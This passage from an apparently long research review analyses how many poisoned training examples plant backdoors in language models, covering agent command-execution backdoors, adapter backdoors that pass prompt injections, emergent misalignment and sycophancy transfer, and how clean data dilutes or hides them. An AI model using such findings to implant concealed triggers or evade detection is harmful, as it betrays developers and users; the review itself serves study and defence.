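This is strong evidence that a large share of poison is not enough if the count is too low. The team also concludes that a bigger clean dataset gives no protection, but the experiment can't establish that. With at most 3,181 clean examples, 750 poisoned ones are always at least 19% of the data, so the sweep provides no evidence about 1,000 poisoned examples in a set of 100,000.

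*SilentCall* also overstates the case against proportions by saying that success showed no steady trend across poisoning rates. The backdoor took hold in none of the 18 runs where poison was under 15% of the data, 22 of 48 at 25–35%, 6 of 17 at 35–45%, 12 of 25 at 45–55% and all four above 65%. The success rate dipped at 35–45% but clearly rose overall, as one would expect from a sweep in which runs with more poison usually also had a higher share of it.

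The clean examples instead affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. They were the same conversations as the poisoned ones, but with an earlier date and without the malicious command. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors fired on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when there were fewer. The other models had learned the malicious command but often ran it without the trigger, which would make their backdoors much easier to catch.

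The team thinks this depends on the balance between the two kinds of example, but the number of clean examples predicts the outcome even better. With at least 1,988 clean examples, 34 of 35 successful backdoors stayed tied to the trigger, whatever the balance, compared with only 4 of 28 with 1,591 or fewer. This threshold was chosen after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test, but it suggests that the model may need a minimum number of clean examples to learn not to show the backdoor behaviour without the trigger. If so, the developer's clean data helps an attacker who supplies only the poison by keeping the backdoor hidden.

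### A threshold of 23

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found a much lower threshold. An *adapter* is a small set of extra parameters that adjusts a model for one task while the original parameters stay frozen, and developers share them in large numbers on public sites. Lelle trained adapters to spot *prompt injections*, text meant to hijack a model by giving it new instructions. The backdoor made the adapter label injections that contained a trigger as harmless.

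Lelle added different numbers of poisoned examples to a clean training set of 546. With a base model of 1.5 billion parameters, ten poisoned examples had no effect. The average attack success rate over three runs was 31% with 15 examples, 56% with 19 and 92% with 23. In between, the results varied a lot from run to run, and 22 examples did slightly worse on average than 20. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at around 95% throughout.

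The threshold moved when Lelle changed the set-up:

| Change | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Base model of 7 billion parameters | 58% with 5 poisoned examples, near its maximum by 15 |
| Adapter with half the capacity | 53% with 25, compared with 100% at the original capacity |
| Different trigger | 79% with 25 |
| Llama base model of 1 billion parameters | 71% with 25, ranging from about 30% to over 90% between runs |

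Lelle reports these thresholds partly as percentages, such as 4.2% for 23 examples. (That is 23 divided by the 546 clean examples, and the share of the whole training set is 4.0%.) But all the adapters were trained on the same clean data, so the experiment cannot show whether 23 examples would still be enough in a training set of 5,000 or whether the attacker would need to poison 4% of it.

The answer might depend on how the developer sets the length of training. Lelle trained every adapter for 200 steps of 16 examples, so each adapter went through its data between five and six times. If the clean set were ten times as large and the number of steps stayed at 200, the adapter would train only once on about half of the data, including about half of the poison, and never on the rest. Under a fixed training budget, adding clean data reduces how often the model trains on each poisoned example,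 which is enough to make the proportion of poison matter. Souly and colleagues avoided this by training longer on larger datasets.

### Comparing thresholds

| Source | Backdoor | Poisoned examples needed | Times the model saw each one | Range of clean data tested on one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish, in pretraining | Over 100, at most 250 | 1 | Fourfold |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German, in fine-tuning | 50 to 90 | 1 | Hundredfold |
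| *SilentCall* | Extra command, in fine-tuning | At least 750, often over 1,000 | 2 | Fourfold |
| Lelle | Wrong label, in a 1.5-billion-parameter model's adapter | About 23 | 5 to 6 | None |

The number of documents needed to plant a backdoor can stay constant as training data grow and still differ greatly from one backdoor to another. The figure of 250 documents applies to one behaviour, trained in one way. The attack on the agent in *SilentCall* needed about three times as many examples, while the attack on Lelle's adapters needed about a tenth as many.

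More complex behaviours may need more poison, but the experiments also differ in model, learning rate and length of training. The gap between Lelle's adapters and the agent narrows from about 33-fold to 12-fold when we count how many times the model saw poison instead of how many poisoned examples there were. The remaining gap could be due to the behaviour or any of the other differences.

A recent pretraining experiment suggests that backdooring an agent takes far more documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn it into an agent. They tested whether a trigger would make it run an attacker's command, with 32 attempts per task. When 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, or about 500,000 short documents, the agent ran the command at least once on 20% of tasks. The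 rate was 0.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents and 1.4% with 2,500. Each result comes from one training run, so the difference between the last two is probably noise.

By this measure, the backdoor hardly ever worked, even with ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed. Part of the reason may be that the backdoor had to survive later training, which Souly and colleagues left out of their main experiment. The type of trigger also mattered: at the same dose of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues got an average success rate of 93% with a trigger made of ordinary text and 10% with a rare string of symbols. They kept the size of the clean dataset fixed, so their results do not show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the data.

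The behaviours that are easiest to implant differ from model to model. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that a backdoor causing wrong classifications worked almost every time in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, but only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. Yet that model was the most susceptible to a backdoor that stopped it refusing requests. A threshold measured on one model may be a poor guide to the threshold for another, even for the same behaviour.

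Some kinds of poisoning may have no threshold. The brand preference that Graf and colleagues planted needed no trigger, and it grew gradually with the amount of poisoned data. In their smallest model, poisoning 0.001% of tokens shifted the preference by 3.0 percentage points, 0.01% shifted it by 9.5, and 0.1% shifted it by 18.6. For an attacker who wants to shift a model's opinions, the number of documents required depends on the size of the shift they want.

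## Why can the number of poisoned examples matter more than their share?

Clean data almost never contains an invented trigger, such as the white square stamped on the handwritten digits, so the poisoned examples are nearly all the evidence a model has about it. A second explanation is that larger models offset dilution by learning more from each example. It has less support, because Souly and colleagues saw little dilution when they varied the amount of clean data for a model of fixed size. Theorists have also tried to calculate how much poisoned data it takes to change a prediction, but none of the theories below yields the threshold of about 250 documents for the gibberish backdoor.

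### Evidence about a trigger

Suppose a learner predicts what follows a word by counting. If the word is followed by gibberish in 250 poisoned documents and by normal text in *c* clean ones, the learner puts the probability of gibberish at 250/(250 + *c*). If no clean document contains the word, that probability is 100%, whether the rest of the training set holds a million documents or a billion. With 1,000 clean uses it is 20%, and with 100,000 it is 0.25%. The attack therefore works with an invented string but not with a common word such as "the".

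Unrelated clean data could dilute the poison slightly, because a language model doesn't learn about each word separately. It also learns from ordinary text that odd strings rarely change what comes next, and more clean text strengthens that expectation. But the effect should be small. Suppose a model trained on *N* documents starts with odds of one in *N* that a particular string causes gibberish, and that ordinary documents break into gibberish one time in a thousand. Each poisoned document then multiplies the odds by about 1,000, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of *N*. An ideal reasoner would believe in the trigger after three poisoned documents, whether the training set had 7 million documents or 155 million, roughly the sizes of the smallest and largest standard runs by Souly and colleagues.

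Real models needed far more than three poisoned examples, probably mostly because training adjusts a model's parameters slowly. That would also explain why the learning rate had such a large effect on the threshold.

The formulas that Souly and colleagues fitted to their data show an even weaker dependence on *N*. In the formula for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an attacker needs about five more poisoned examples when the amount of clean data grows a hundredfold. The formula for Pythia contains no term for clean data.

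Clean data can weaken a backdoor quickly if they are relevant to it. After teaching GPT-3.5-Turbo to switch to German when it saw a trigger, the team fine-tuned it further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these cut the attack success rate to below 30%. In a separate test on Llama, the team used up to 100,000 ordinary instructions, which also wore away a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning. The comparison is rough because the models and backdoors differ, but it suggests that clean examples can counteract poison by sharing its behaviour as well as its trigger.

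### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Suppose the best possible learner needs at least *n* clean examples to get a particular prediction right with a given reliability. Wang and colleagues' *Lethal Dose Conjecture* is that no defence can tolerate more than *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*, up to a constant factor. With that many poisoned examples, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data, and who can both insert and remove examples, can make the prediction no better than a guess. The intuition is that if one example in *n* is poisoned, a random sample of *n* examples will contain one poisoned example on average.

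Their more formal argument compares two possible worlds in which the right prediction differs. The *total variation distance* δ between the worlds is the largest difference in the probability that they assign to any event. It is possible to pair examples from one world with examples from the other so that the two members of a pair differ only a fraction δ of the time. Two results follow:

- A set of *n* clean examples differs between the worlds with probability at most *n*δ. A learner therefore needs at least about 1/δ examples to tell the worlds apart.
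- An attacker can turn a training set from one world into a training set from the other by replacing only the examples that differ, which is δ*N* of them on average.

If δ is 1 in 10,000, a set of 1,000 examples is the same in both worlds at least 90% of the time. With a million examples, an attacker can make the worlds indistinguishable to any learner by replacing about 100 of them.

These results don't quite establish the conjecture in general, because *n* can be much larger than 1/δ when labels are noisy. If the labels for a single input are right only 51% of the time, for example, a learner needs about 4,100 of them before the majority is right with 90% probability. The conjecture therefore implies a lethal dose of about 240 for a million labels. But the right label leads by about 20,000 in a set of that size, and the attacker must add or remove that many labels to produce a tie. The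 ratio between these two numbers grows without limit as the labels' accuracy approaches 50%, so the conjecture is too pessimistic when labels are very noisy.

It works much better in the pure memorisation case described earlier, provided the labels are reliable. Suppose a training set has one million examples spread evenly over 10,000 unrelated inputs. A learner that draws examples at random must draw about 6,900 for a 50% chance of seeing a given input, and about 23,000 for a 90% chance. So *n* is on the order of 10,000 and the lethal dose on the order of 100.

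A direct count gives the same answer, because each input has about 100 clean examples. In the proof by Wang and colleagues, the attacker removes all the clean examples of the target input, so the learner has to guess. An attacker who can only add data needs about 100 examples with the same wrong label to outnumber the clean ones. Either way, changing 0.01% of the training set is enough to overturn the prediction for one input.

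### Where the new data go

For a fixed task, the conjecture supports measuring the threat as a proportion, because *n* is fixed and the lethal dose *N*/*n* grows in proportion to the training set. But larger training sets usually cover more subjects as well as the same subjects in more depth. The table extends the memorisation example to both kinds of growth.

| Training examples | Unrelated inputs | Clean examples per input | Poison needed to match them | Share of training set |
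|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.001% |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 100 | 100 | 0.00001% |

As a training set grows, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays constant if the new data cover new inputs. If the new data cover the same inputs, that number has to grow in proportion to the training set.

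This suggests that the most useful denominator is the number of relevant clean examples, meaning those that affect the model's behavior on the same inputs as the poison. For a newly invented trigger, there are almost no such examples, so *N* has little effect on the outcome.

This inference goes beyond what Wang and colleagues proved. Their memorisation case assumes that inputs are unrelated, but a language model can generalise from an ordinary prompt to the same prompt with a strange string attached. The German questions with English answers are also relevant to some degree.

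### Attacks on overall accuracy

The conjecture concerns single predictions. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that it can be "overly pessimistic" when an attacker can only add examples and wants to lower a model's overall accuracy. They also point out that *n* is usually unknown, which makes the conjecture less useful for forecasting.

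Researchers tested the best available attacks on linear classifiers, adding poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. The error rate rose by less than 4 percentage points for telling handwritten 6s from 9s, about 9 points for telling dogs from fish in photographs, and more than 30 points for detecting spam in the Enron email collection. Based on their theory, the researchers attribute much of the variation to how far apart the classes are, how tightly each one clusters, and how extreme a poisoned example can be while remaining a valid input.

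The same share of poisoned examples can therefore do very different amounts of damage to different datasets. But Suya and colleagues also proved that, for many well-behaved linear models, the worst damage an attacker can do with a given share approaches a fixed value as the training set grows. So the share is still the right unit for measuring the threat to these models' overall accuracy.

### Why models learn from rare examples

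Training a model to disregard anything it has seen only a few times might protect it from poisoning, but Feldman (2019) showed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that this would also make the model less accurate. Real data contain many subpopulations, such as a particular species of bird photographed in flight, and most of them are rare. A learner may have only one example of a subpopulation and no other way to infer its label, so it has to memorise that example to get similar cases right.

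Feldman considers 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the *i*th most common subpopulation is 1/*i* as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the examples would each be the only one from its subpopulation. A learner that failed to fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

Some lone examples belong to subpopulations common enough to appear again, while others are outliers that may never recur. The learner cannot tell which is which from one example, so its best policy is to memorise the label as long as that label is more likely to be right than any alternative. But when an example in a well-populated group has a wrong label, the other examples reveal the correct one.

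Feldman's argument about accuracy and privacy also has an implication for poisoning. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, notes that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare subpopulations. A few poisoned documents about an unfamiliar trigger may likewise resemble a few about an obscure fact. If so, a training method that ignored the poisoned documents would also fail to learn some obscure facts.

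How much that would reduce performance in practice is less certain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments on images and language support Feldman's theory, but that it is unclear how well the formal results apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that the reduction could be larger than Feldman estimated, because models may combine memorised rare examples to handle new cases.

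### Attacks on subpopulations

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) tested how much poison it takes to make a model fail on one group of inputs. They divided each dataset into clusters of similar examples, then added mislabeled examples from one cluster. They set the amount of poison relative to the cluster's size, which is close to measuring it against the relevant clean data.

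The table shows the average rise in error on the five worst-hit clusters when the attacker added about as many poisoned examples as the cluster had clean ones. The counts and shares are for the larger models.

| Task | Poisoned examples | Share of clean training set | Rise in error, smaller model | Rise in error, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from photographs of faces | 38 | 0.5% | 13 points | 39 points |
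| Sentiment of film reviews | 136 | 1.1% | 3 points | 13 points |
| Object in a photograph (CIFAR-10) | 181 | 0.7% | 33 points | 62 points |

Accuracy on everything else fell by no more than about 3 points on average. These are the worst-hit clusters, so a typical cluster would have been affected less.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on defences, using a simplified version of Feldman's model. They assumed that the learner chooses labels one subpopulation at a time. If there are *m* subpopulations among *N* examples, the smallest has at most *N*/*m* members, and an attacker who adds that many poisoned examples can prevent the learner from reliably labelling that subpopulation correctly. With a million examples and 10,000 subpopulations, the attacker needs at most 100 poisoned examples, the same number as in the memorisation example.

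Real models are harder to control. Even with twice as many poisoned examples as clean ones, no subpopulation fell to zero accuracy. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that vulnerability also varied widely between subpopulations within a single census dataset, even under the strongest attacks. Group size is a better guide to vulnerability than the size of the whole training set, but it leaves much of this variation unexplained. Some groups may be safer because the model can learn from clean examples of similar groups.

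### Feature learning

The two models in the faces experiment started from the same pretrained network. In the smaller one, training adjusted only the last layer, so the features it extracted from a photograph stayed fixed. In the larger one, training adjusted every layer and could create new features, which is called *feature learning*. This may partly explain why the attack did about three times as much damage to the larger model, although the attacks on the two models targeted different clusters.

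*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a theory of how feature learning helps an attacker. It analyses a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes, each forming a bell-shaped cluster. The attacker takes a share π of the points in one class, moves them a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives them the other class's label. The direction is the trigger, and α is its strength, like how visible a mark is on a photograph.

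Without feature learning, the neuron can only draw a straight boundary between the classes. When there is little poison, training tilts the boundary by an amount proportional to πα. The trigger shifts an input by a distance α in the same direction, so the total push towards the wrong class is proportional to πα².

With feature learning, the neuron also has a term that responds to the square of the distance along the trigger. Training gives this term a weight proportional to πα², and a triggered input multiplies that by another α², so the term's contribution is proportional to πα⁴. To keep the attack success rate constant as the share of poison falls, the attacker must increase the trigger's strength in proportion to π^(−1/2) without feature learning, but only π^(−1/4) with it.

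If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the training set grows twentyfold, the poisoned share falls to a twentieth of its original value. The trigger must then be √20 ≈ 4.5 times as strong without feature learning, and 20^(1/4) ≈ 2.1 times as strong with it. For a hundredfold increase in data, the figures are 10 and 3.2. Dilution therefore still has an effect with feature learning, but a much smaller one.

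Seddik and Seddik overstate the connection when they call their result the theoretical counterpart of the finding by Souly and colleagues. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger in their smallest and largest models. In Seddik and Seddik's theory, if the trigger's strength is fixed, the attack's success depends on the share of poison. The theory also assumes unlimited training data, so the number of poisoned examples does not appear in it.

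The theory could still fit a nearly constant count if the trigger is very strong. In suitable units, success depends on the fraction πα⁴/(4 + πα⁴), which levels off when πα⁴ is large. If πα⁴ starts at 1,000, a twentyfold dilution reduces it to 50 but lowers the fraction only from 99.6% to 92.6%. A rare string might be that strong a trigger for a language model, but Seddik and Seddik tested no text triggers.

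Their experiments also differ greatly from pretraining. In the main tests, they simulated clusters to match image datasets and poisoned at least 1% of one class, a rate thousands of times higher than in the largest model trained by Souly and colleagues. On the data modelled on handwritten digits, with 1% poison and a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without it. They had pointed the neuron's squared term directly at the trigger, which favours the attacker. A direction learned in training reached between 60% and 95% of the best possible alignment.

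If the theory applies to language models, a fixed number of poisoned examples should eventually stop working as the amount of clean data grows. In the example above, diluting the poisoned examples another hundredfold would reduce πα⁴ from 50 to 0.5 and the fraction from 92.6% to 11%.

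## When is a small fixed number of poisoned examples too few?

Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to create a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish when it sees a string that ordinary text never contains. This is a simple response to learn, and they tested it straight after pretraining. The same number can be far too few for a behaviour that is harder to learn, that clean examples contradict, or that has to survive further training. Research on memorisation also shows that a model can retain less from a fixed number of examples when its training set is larger.

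### Memorised passages

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained eight language models to measure how well they memorise particular texts. The models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination, the team trained one model on web text alone and another on the same text with insertions, including book passages and made-up biographies. They randomly assigned each of these texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions came to about 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger.

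Both corpora contained the same insertions, so the number of copies stayed fixed while their share fell to a fifth. The 8-billion-parameter model memorised the inserted texts less well after training on the larger corpus on nearly every test. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a password, which a model memorises better when it appears once in a small corpus than once in a large one. The closest equivalent in their data was a long random identifier in each biography.

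The conclusion that relative frequency determines the risk goes further than results from two corpus sizes can establish. If only relative frequency mattered, 16 copies of a text in 100 billion tokens should lead to as much memorization as 80 copies in 500 billion. The results show that corpus size matters, but not that the number of copies needed grows in exact proportion to it.

Dilution gave little protection to texts with many copies. The team tested whether an outsider could tell passages it had inserted from similar ones it had left out, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus, the best score for passages from little-known books was 0.55 with one copy, 0.62 with four, 0.81 with 16 and nearly 1 with 64.

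The number of copies needed also depends on the test. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised the probability the model assigned to the passage's words, but a test of exact recall showed no effect until there were 16 copies.

### Forgetting

A model can also forget a text after it stops training on it. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, inserting the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. The model trained on the texts only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end. The model trained on them only in the last quarter memorised more than a model trained on them throughout.

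Forgetting could explain why the share matters. Suppose each copy leaves a trace of strength 1, which shrinks by a factor of e^(−*t*/τ) after another *t* tokens of training, so that τ measures how long a memory lasts. If *k* copies are spread evenly over *N* tokens, their combined strength at the end is

*k* × (τ/*N*) × (1 − e^(−*N*/τ)).

When *N* is much smaller than τ, the remaining trace is close to that of *k* fresh copies, so it depends on the number of poisoned examples. When *N* is much larger than τ, the trace is close to *k*τ/*N*, so it depends on their share of the data. If τ is 25 billion tokens, 16 copies spread over 100 billion tokens leave as strong a trace as about four fresh copies, and 16 spread over 500 billion leave less than one. If all 16 fall in the first quarter of the 100-billion-token run, they leave the equivalent of half a copy, compared with ten if they fall in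 the last quarter. This value of τ is illustrative, but it gives the same pattern as the experiments.

The gibberish backdoor hardly weakened when Souly and colleagues quadrupled the clean data without changing the model's size. On this account, the backdoor's τ would have to be much longer. If τ were a trillion tokens, 250 documents would be equivalent to 248 fresh ones over 20 billion tokens and 240 over 80 billion, a difference too small to notice. Over the 32 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4, they would be equivalent to about eight. So a number that looks constant across the corpora tested so far might still be too small for a much larger one.

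A passage would be expected to fade faster than this kind of backdoor, for several reasons. Every batch of clean text adjusts the model's predictions for the ordinary words in a passage, but has little effect on what the model predicts after an invented trigger. To recall a passage exactly, the model must also get many particular tokens right, while almost any nonsense counts as gibberish. The 250 poisoned documents all taught the same rule, so they are more like a passage with 256 copies than one with four. The 8-billion-parameter *Hubble* model still clearly remembered passages with 256 copies after training on 500 billion tokens.

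### Backdoors in agents

The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted had to survive a full course of clean training. Besides their 4-billion-parameter model, they pretrained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They then fine-tuned the models on instructions and command-line tasks, trained them to prefer safer answers, and finally rewarded them for completing tasks that a program could check.

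With 0.1% poison and the ordinary-text trigger, the largest model issued the attacker's command in 50.9% of individual tries. Given 32 tries per task, it issued the command at least once on 92.7% of tasks. These rates were 10.9% and 51.9% for the middle model, and 0.7% and 13.1% for the smallest.

To test doses below those 500,000 or so documents, the team trained each model on a corpus of about 25 tokens per parameter, with one run per combination. The table shows the share of tasks on which at least one of 32 tries succeeded. The trigger was a rare string, except in the runs for the middle model with 2,500 documents and the largest model with 250, which used ordinary text.

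| Model | Training tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 15 billion | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 40 billion | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion parameters | 100 billion | 0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

With 250 poisoned documents, no model issued the command in about 32,000 tries. Each document was only around 200 tokens long, so the set contained an eighth as much text as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. But 2,500 of these short documents, which contained slightly more text than the gibberish experiment's 250, also had almost no effect.

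Neither the count nor the share of poisoned documents explains the results with 50,000 documents. The count was the same for all three models, but the attack succeeded far more often on the mid-sized model than on the others. The share was highest for the smallest model, at 0.07%, yet the attack succeeded least often there. On the mid-sized model, the attack also succeeded more often with 50,000 documents in 40 billion tokens than with 500,000 in 100 billion, where the success rate averaged 4.0% and never exceeded 9.4% in three runs.

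The smaller corpus may have helped the attack, or the single run may have been lucky. Chance had a large effect elsewhere, since three runs of the largest model with the rare string and 0.1% poison had success rates from 3.8% to 20.0%. These experiments show that 250 documents can be too few, but not how many would be enough or how that number changes with the amount of clean data.

The form of the poisoned documents mattered at least as much as the amount of poison. With 0.1% poison and the ordinary-text trigger, changing how the documents presented the same rule raised the largest model's success rate from 3.2% to 92.7%. An attacker who designed the documents poorly could fail even with hundreds of thousands of them.

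Larger models were easier to backdoor in these experiments, but this isn't a general rule. Even a large share of poisoned data can work in one model and fail in another. *ToxScreen* reports the strongest result for each kind of backdoor in six models from different families, most of them fine-tuned on data that was 10% poisoned. A backdoor that made answers negative in tone worked 83% of the time in a 1-billion-parameter model and 85% in a 4-billion one, but only 5% in a 7-billion one and 8% in a 70-billion one. Another backdoor, which made the model negative about one named person, worked every time in the 70-billion-parameter model, so that model was not resistant in general.

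### Changes of character

If an attacker wants a model to behave badly everywhere, without a trigger, the poisoned examples have to compete with every clean example of good behaviour. Research on *emergent misalignment* helps show how much bad data this takes. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations.

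*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with varying proportions of good and bad answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. Those shares amount to 1,500 and 4,500 examples, far more than the 50 to 90 that taught GPT-3.5-Turbo to switch to German. Because the total was always 6,000, the experiment cannot show whether the count or the share was responsible.

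Other measurements put the threshold lower. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became much less accurate and less safe with 10% incorrect data. In the 6,000-example experiments, 5% bad data, or 300 examples, noticeably increased a pattern of internal activity that the researchers associated with toxic characters, although the model still passed the misalignment tests. The apparent threshold may therefore be partly due to tests that miss early changes.

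Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that the measured rate of misalignment can depend heavily on the test. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversation. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned in any mixture with up to 90% insecure code. But when they asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the bad training data, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, with rates of 31.2% and 43.3%. Some misalignment remained even at 5% insecure code.

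The difference fits the idea that only relevant clean data dilutes poison. From helpful conversations, the model learns how to answer ordinary questions, but not how to behave when a request looks like a coding task. In a second experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with poisonous ingredients and the rest safe and without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

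Comparing the two insecure-code experiments supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned on ordinary questions when a quarter of its data was secure code, but stayed almost entirely aligned when just a tenth was helpful conversation. The conversations were closer to the test questions, which may be why fewer were needed. But the comparison is loose, because the two teams trained and graded their models separately.

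A small number of bad examples can also change a model's character if a cue separates them from the good ones. Dubiński and colleagues repeated an experiment in which GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography and 3,000 ordinary examples. The questions paired with those 90 answers all asked for an unusual format. After seven passes through the data, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of its answers when a question asked for that format. It behaved normally when the question didn't.

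The number and share of bad examples also don't show how much each one contributes. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing 20% of the bad examples from a dataset could lower a model's misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones the researchers removed.

A trait can pass between models through data that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) trained a copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to agree with users' mistakes, then had it generate lists of random numbers. They fine-tuned a well-behaved copy on between 100 and 8,000 of these lists. Its rate of sycophantic answers jumped by more than 50 percentage points, to about 94%, when the number of lists reached 250.

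The match with the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment is a coincidence. The next lower dose tested was 100, so the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250. Vir and Bhatnagar also mixed in no clean data, so the share of poison was 100% at every dose. Their result shows that a trait can appear suddenly as the number of poisoned examples rises, but not whether clean data would have prevented it.

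### Clean training after the poison

A small amount of clean data can reduce misalignment much more when a model trains on it after the poisoned data than when the two are mixed. In the *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* experiments, mixing 1,500 examples of secure code with 4,500 of insecure code did not prevent misalignment. But after GPT-4o had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, training on fewer than 150 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

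Those scores come from ordinary questions, so they may overstate how well the repair worked. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Its answers to standard questions were almost all aligned. When the questions also requested a Python string, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate for standard questions. That rate is still very low, and most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

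Backdoors also fade under later clean training, though sometimes slowly. When Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on at least 1,700 more batches of ordinary text, its language-switching backdoor gradually weakened. The speed depended on how they had arranged the poisoned data, even though every version of the backdoor had initially worked nearly every time. In another run, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so most of the loss came early. In that case, the exponential formula for forgetting would underestimate how long a weakened backdoor lasts.

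Examples that contradict the backdoor worked much better. The team fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. It made little difference whether they had first trained the model on 52,000 general instructions. Developers can use this remedy without knowing the trigger, but they have to know which behaviour to correct.

The agent backdoor survived, most likely because nothing in the later training contradicted it. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, with the ordinary-text trigger, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning on more than 140,000 clean examples, 91.3% after the safety training, and 92.7% at the end. Before fine-tuning, the model could not follow the format of the test, so its low success rate at that stage is weak evidence of what it had learned. For the same reason, the experiment cannot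 show whether the smaller doses failed because the model never learned the backdoor or because fine-tuning erased it.

In earlier research, backdoors have sometimes survived later training and sometimes not. Souly and colleagues note that in the pretraining experiments by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, gibberish backdoors survived later training while those that bypassed refusals mostly did not. Safety training consists largely of refusals, so it directly targets backdoors that bypass refusals but has little to do with those that produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues also cite work in which Anthropic researchers fine-tuned backdoors into Claude models, and these survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models.

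### When dilution helps

Adding clean data is most likely to help when it shows the right behaviour on the inputs that the attacker wants to affect. Ordinary conversations do this if the bad examples change the model's general character, but not if their effect depends on an invented trigger or an unusual cue that happens to accompany all of them. A developer who doesn't know the cue can add varied data in the hope of covering it, but can't easily check whether that worked.

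Clean data also has to come after the poison to protect the model. More clean pretraining before the poison did not protect Pythia. If poisoned documents are scattered at random through pretraining, some will appear near the end, with little clean text after them.

Dilution works only if the amount of poison grows more slowly than the rest of the data. Bad examples can multiply as fast as the corpus grows if an attacker keeps publishing them or websites copy a bad passage from one another. Wei and colleagues therefore treat a larger corpus as a supplement to removing duplicates, not a substitute.

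Extra data makes the most difference when there is barely enough poison to work. A corpus five times larger may hide a passage that appears four times, but in the *Hubble* experiments, passages that appeared 64 times were still easy to detect after training on 500 billion tokens.

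## How many dishonest raters can corrupt preference data?

Developers often finish training a chatbot on *preference data*, in which people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. A dishonest rater has little influence over pairs that many other people judge, but may control what the model learns about a topic that few others have rated.

### From comparisons to training

In the older method, developers first train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score. The Bradley–Terry formula, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

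P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.41 gives 60% and a lead of 1.39 gives 80%. Training reduces the average of −ln *P* over all the comparisons, where *P* is the probability the formula gives to the rater's actual choice. The value of −ln *P* is 0.22 when *P* is 80% and 1.61 when *P* is 20%. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot write answers with high scores. The whole process is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

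*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model. It keeps the formula and the loss but replaces each answer's score with

β × ln(π / π₀),

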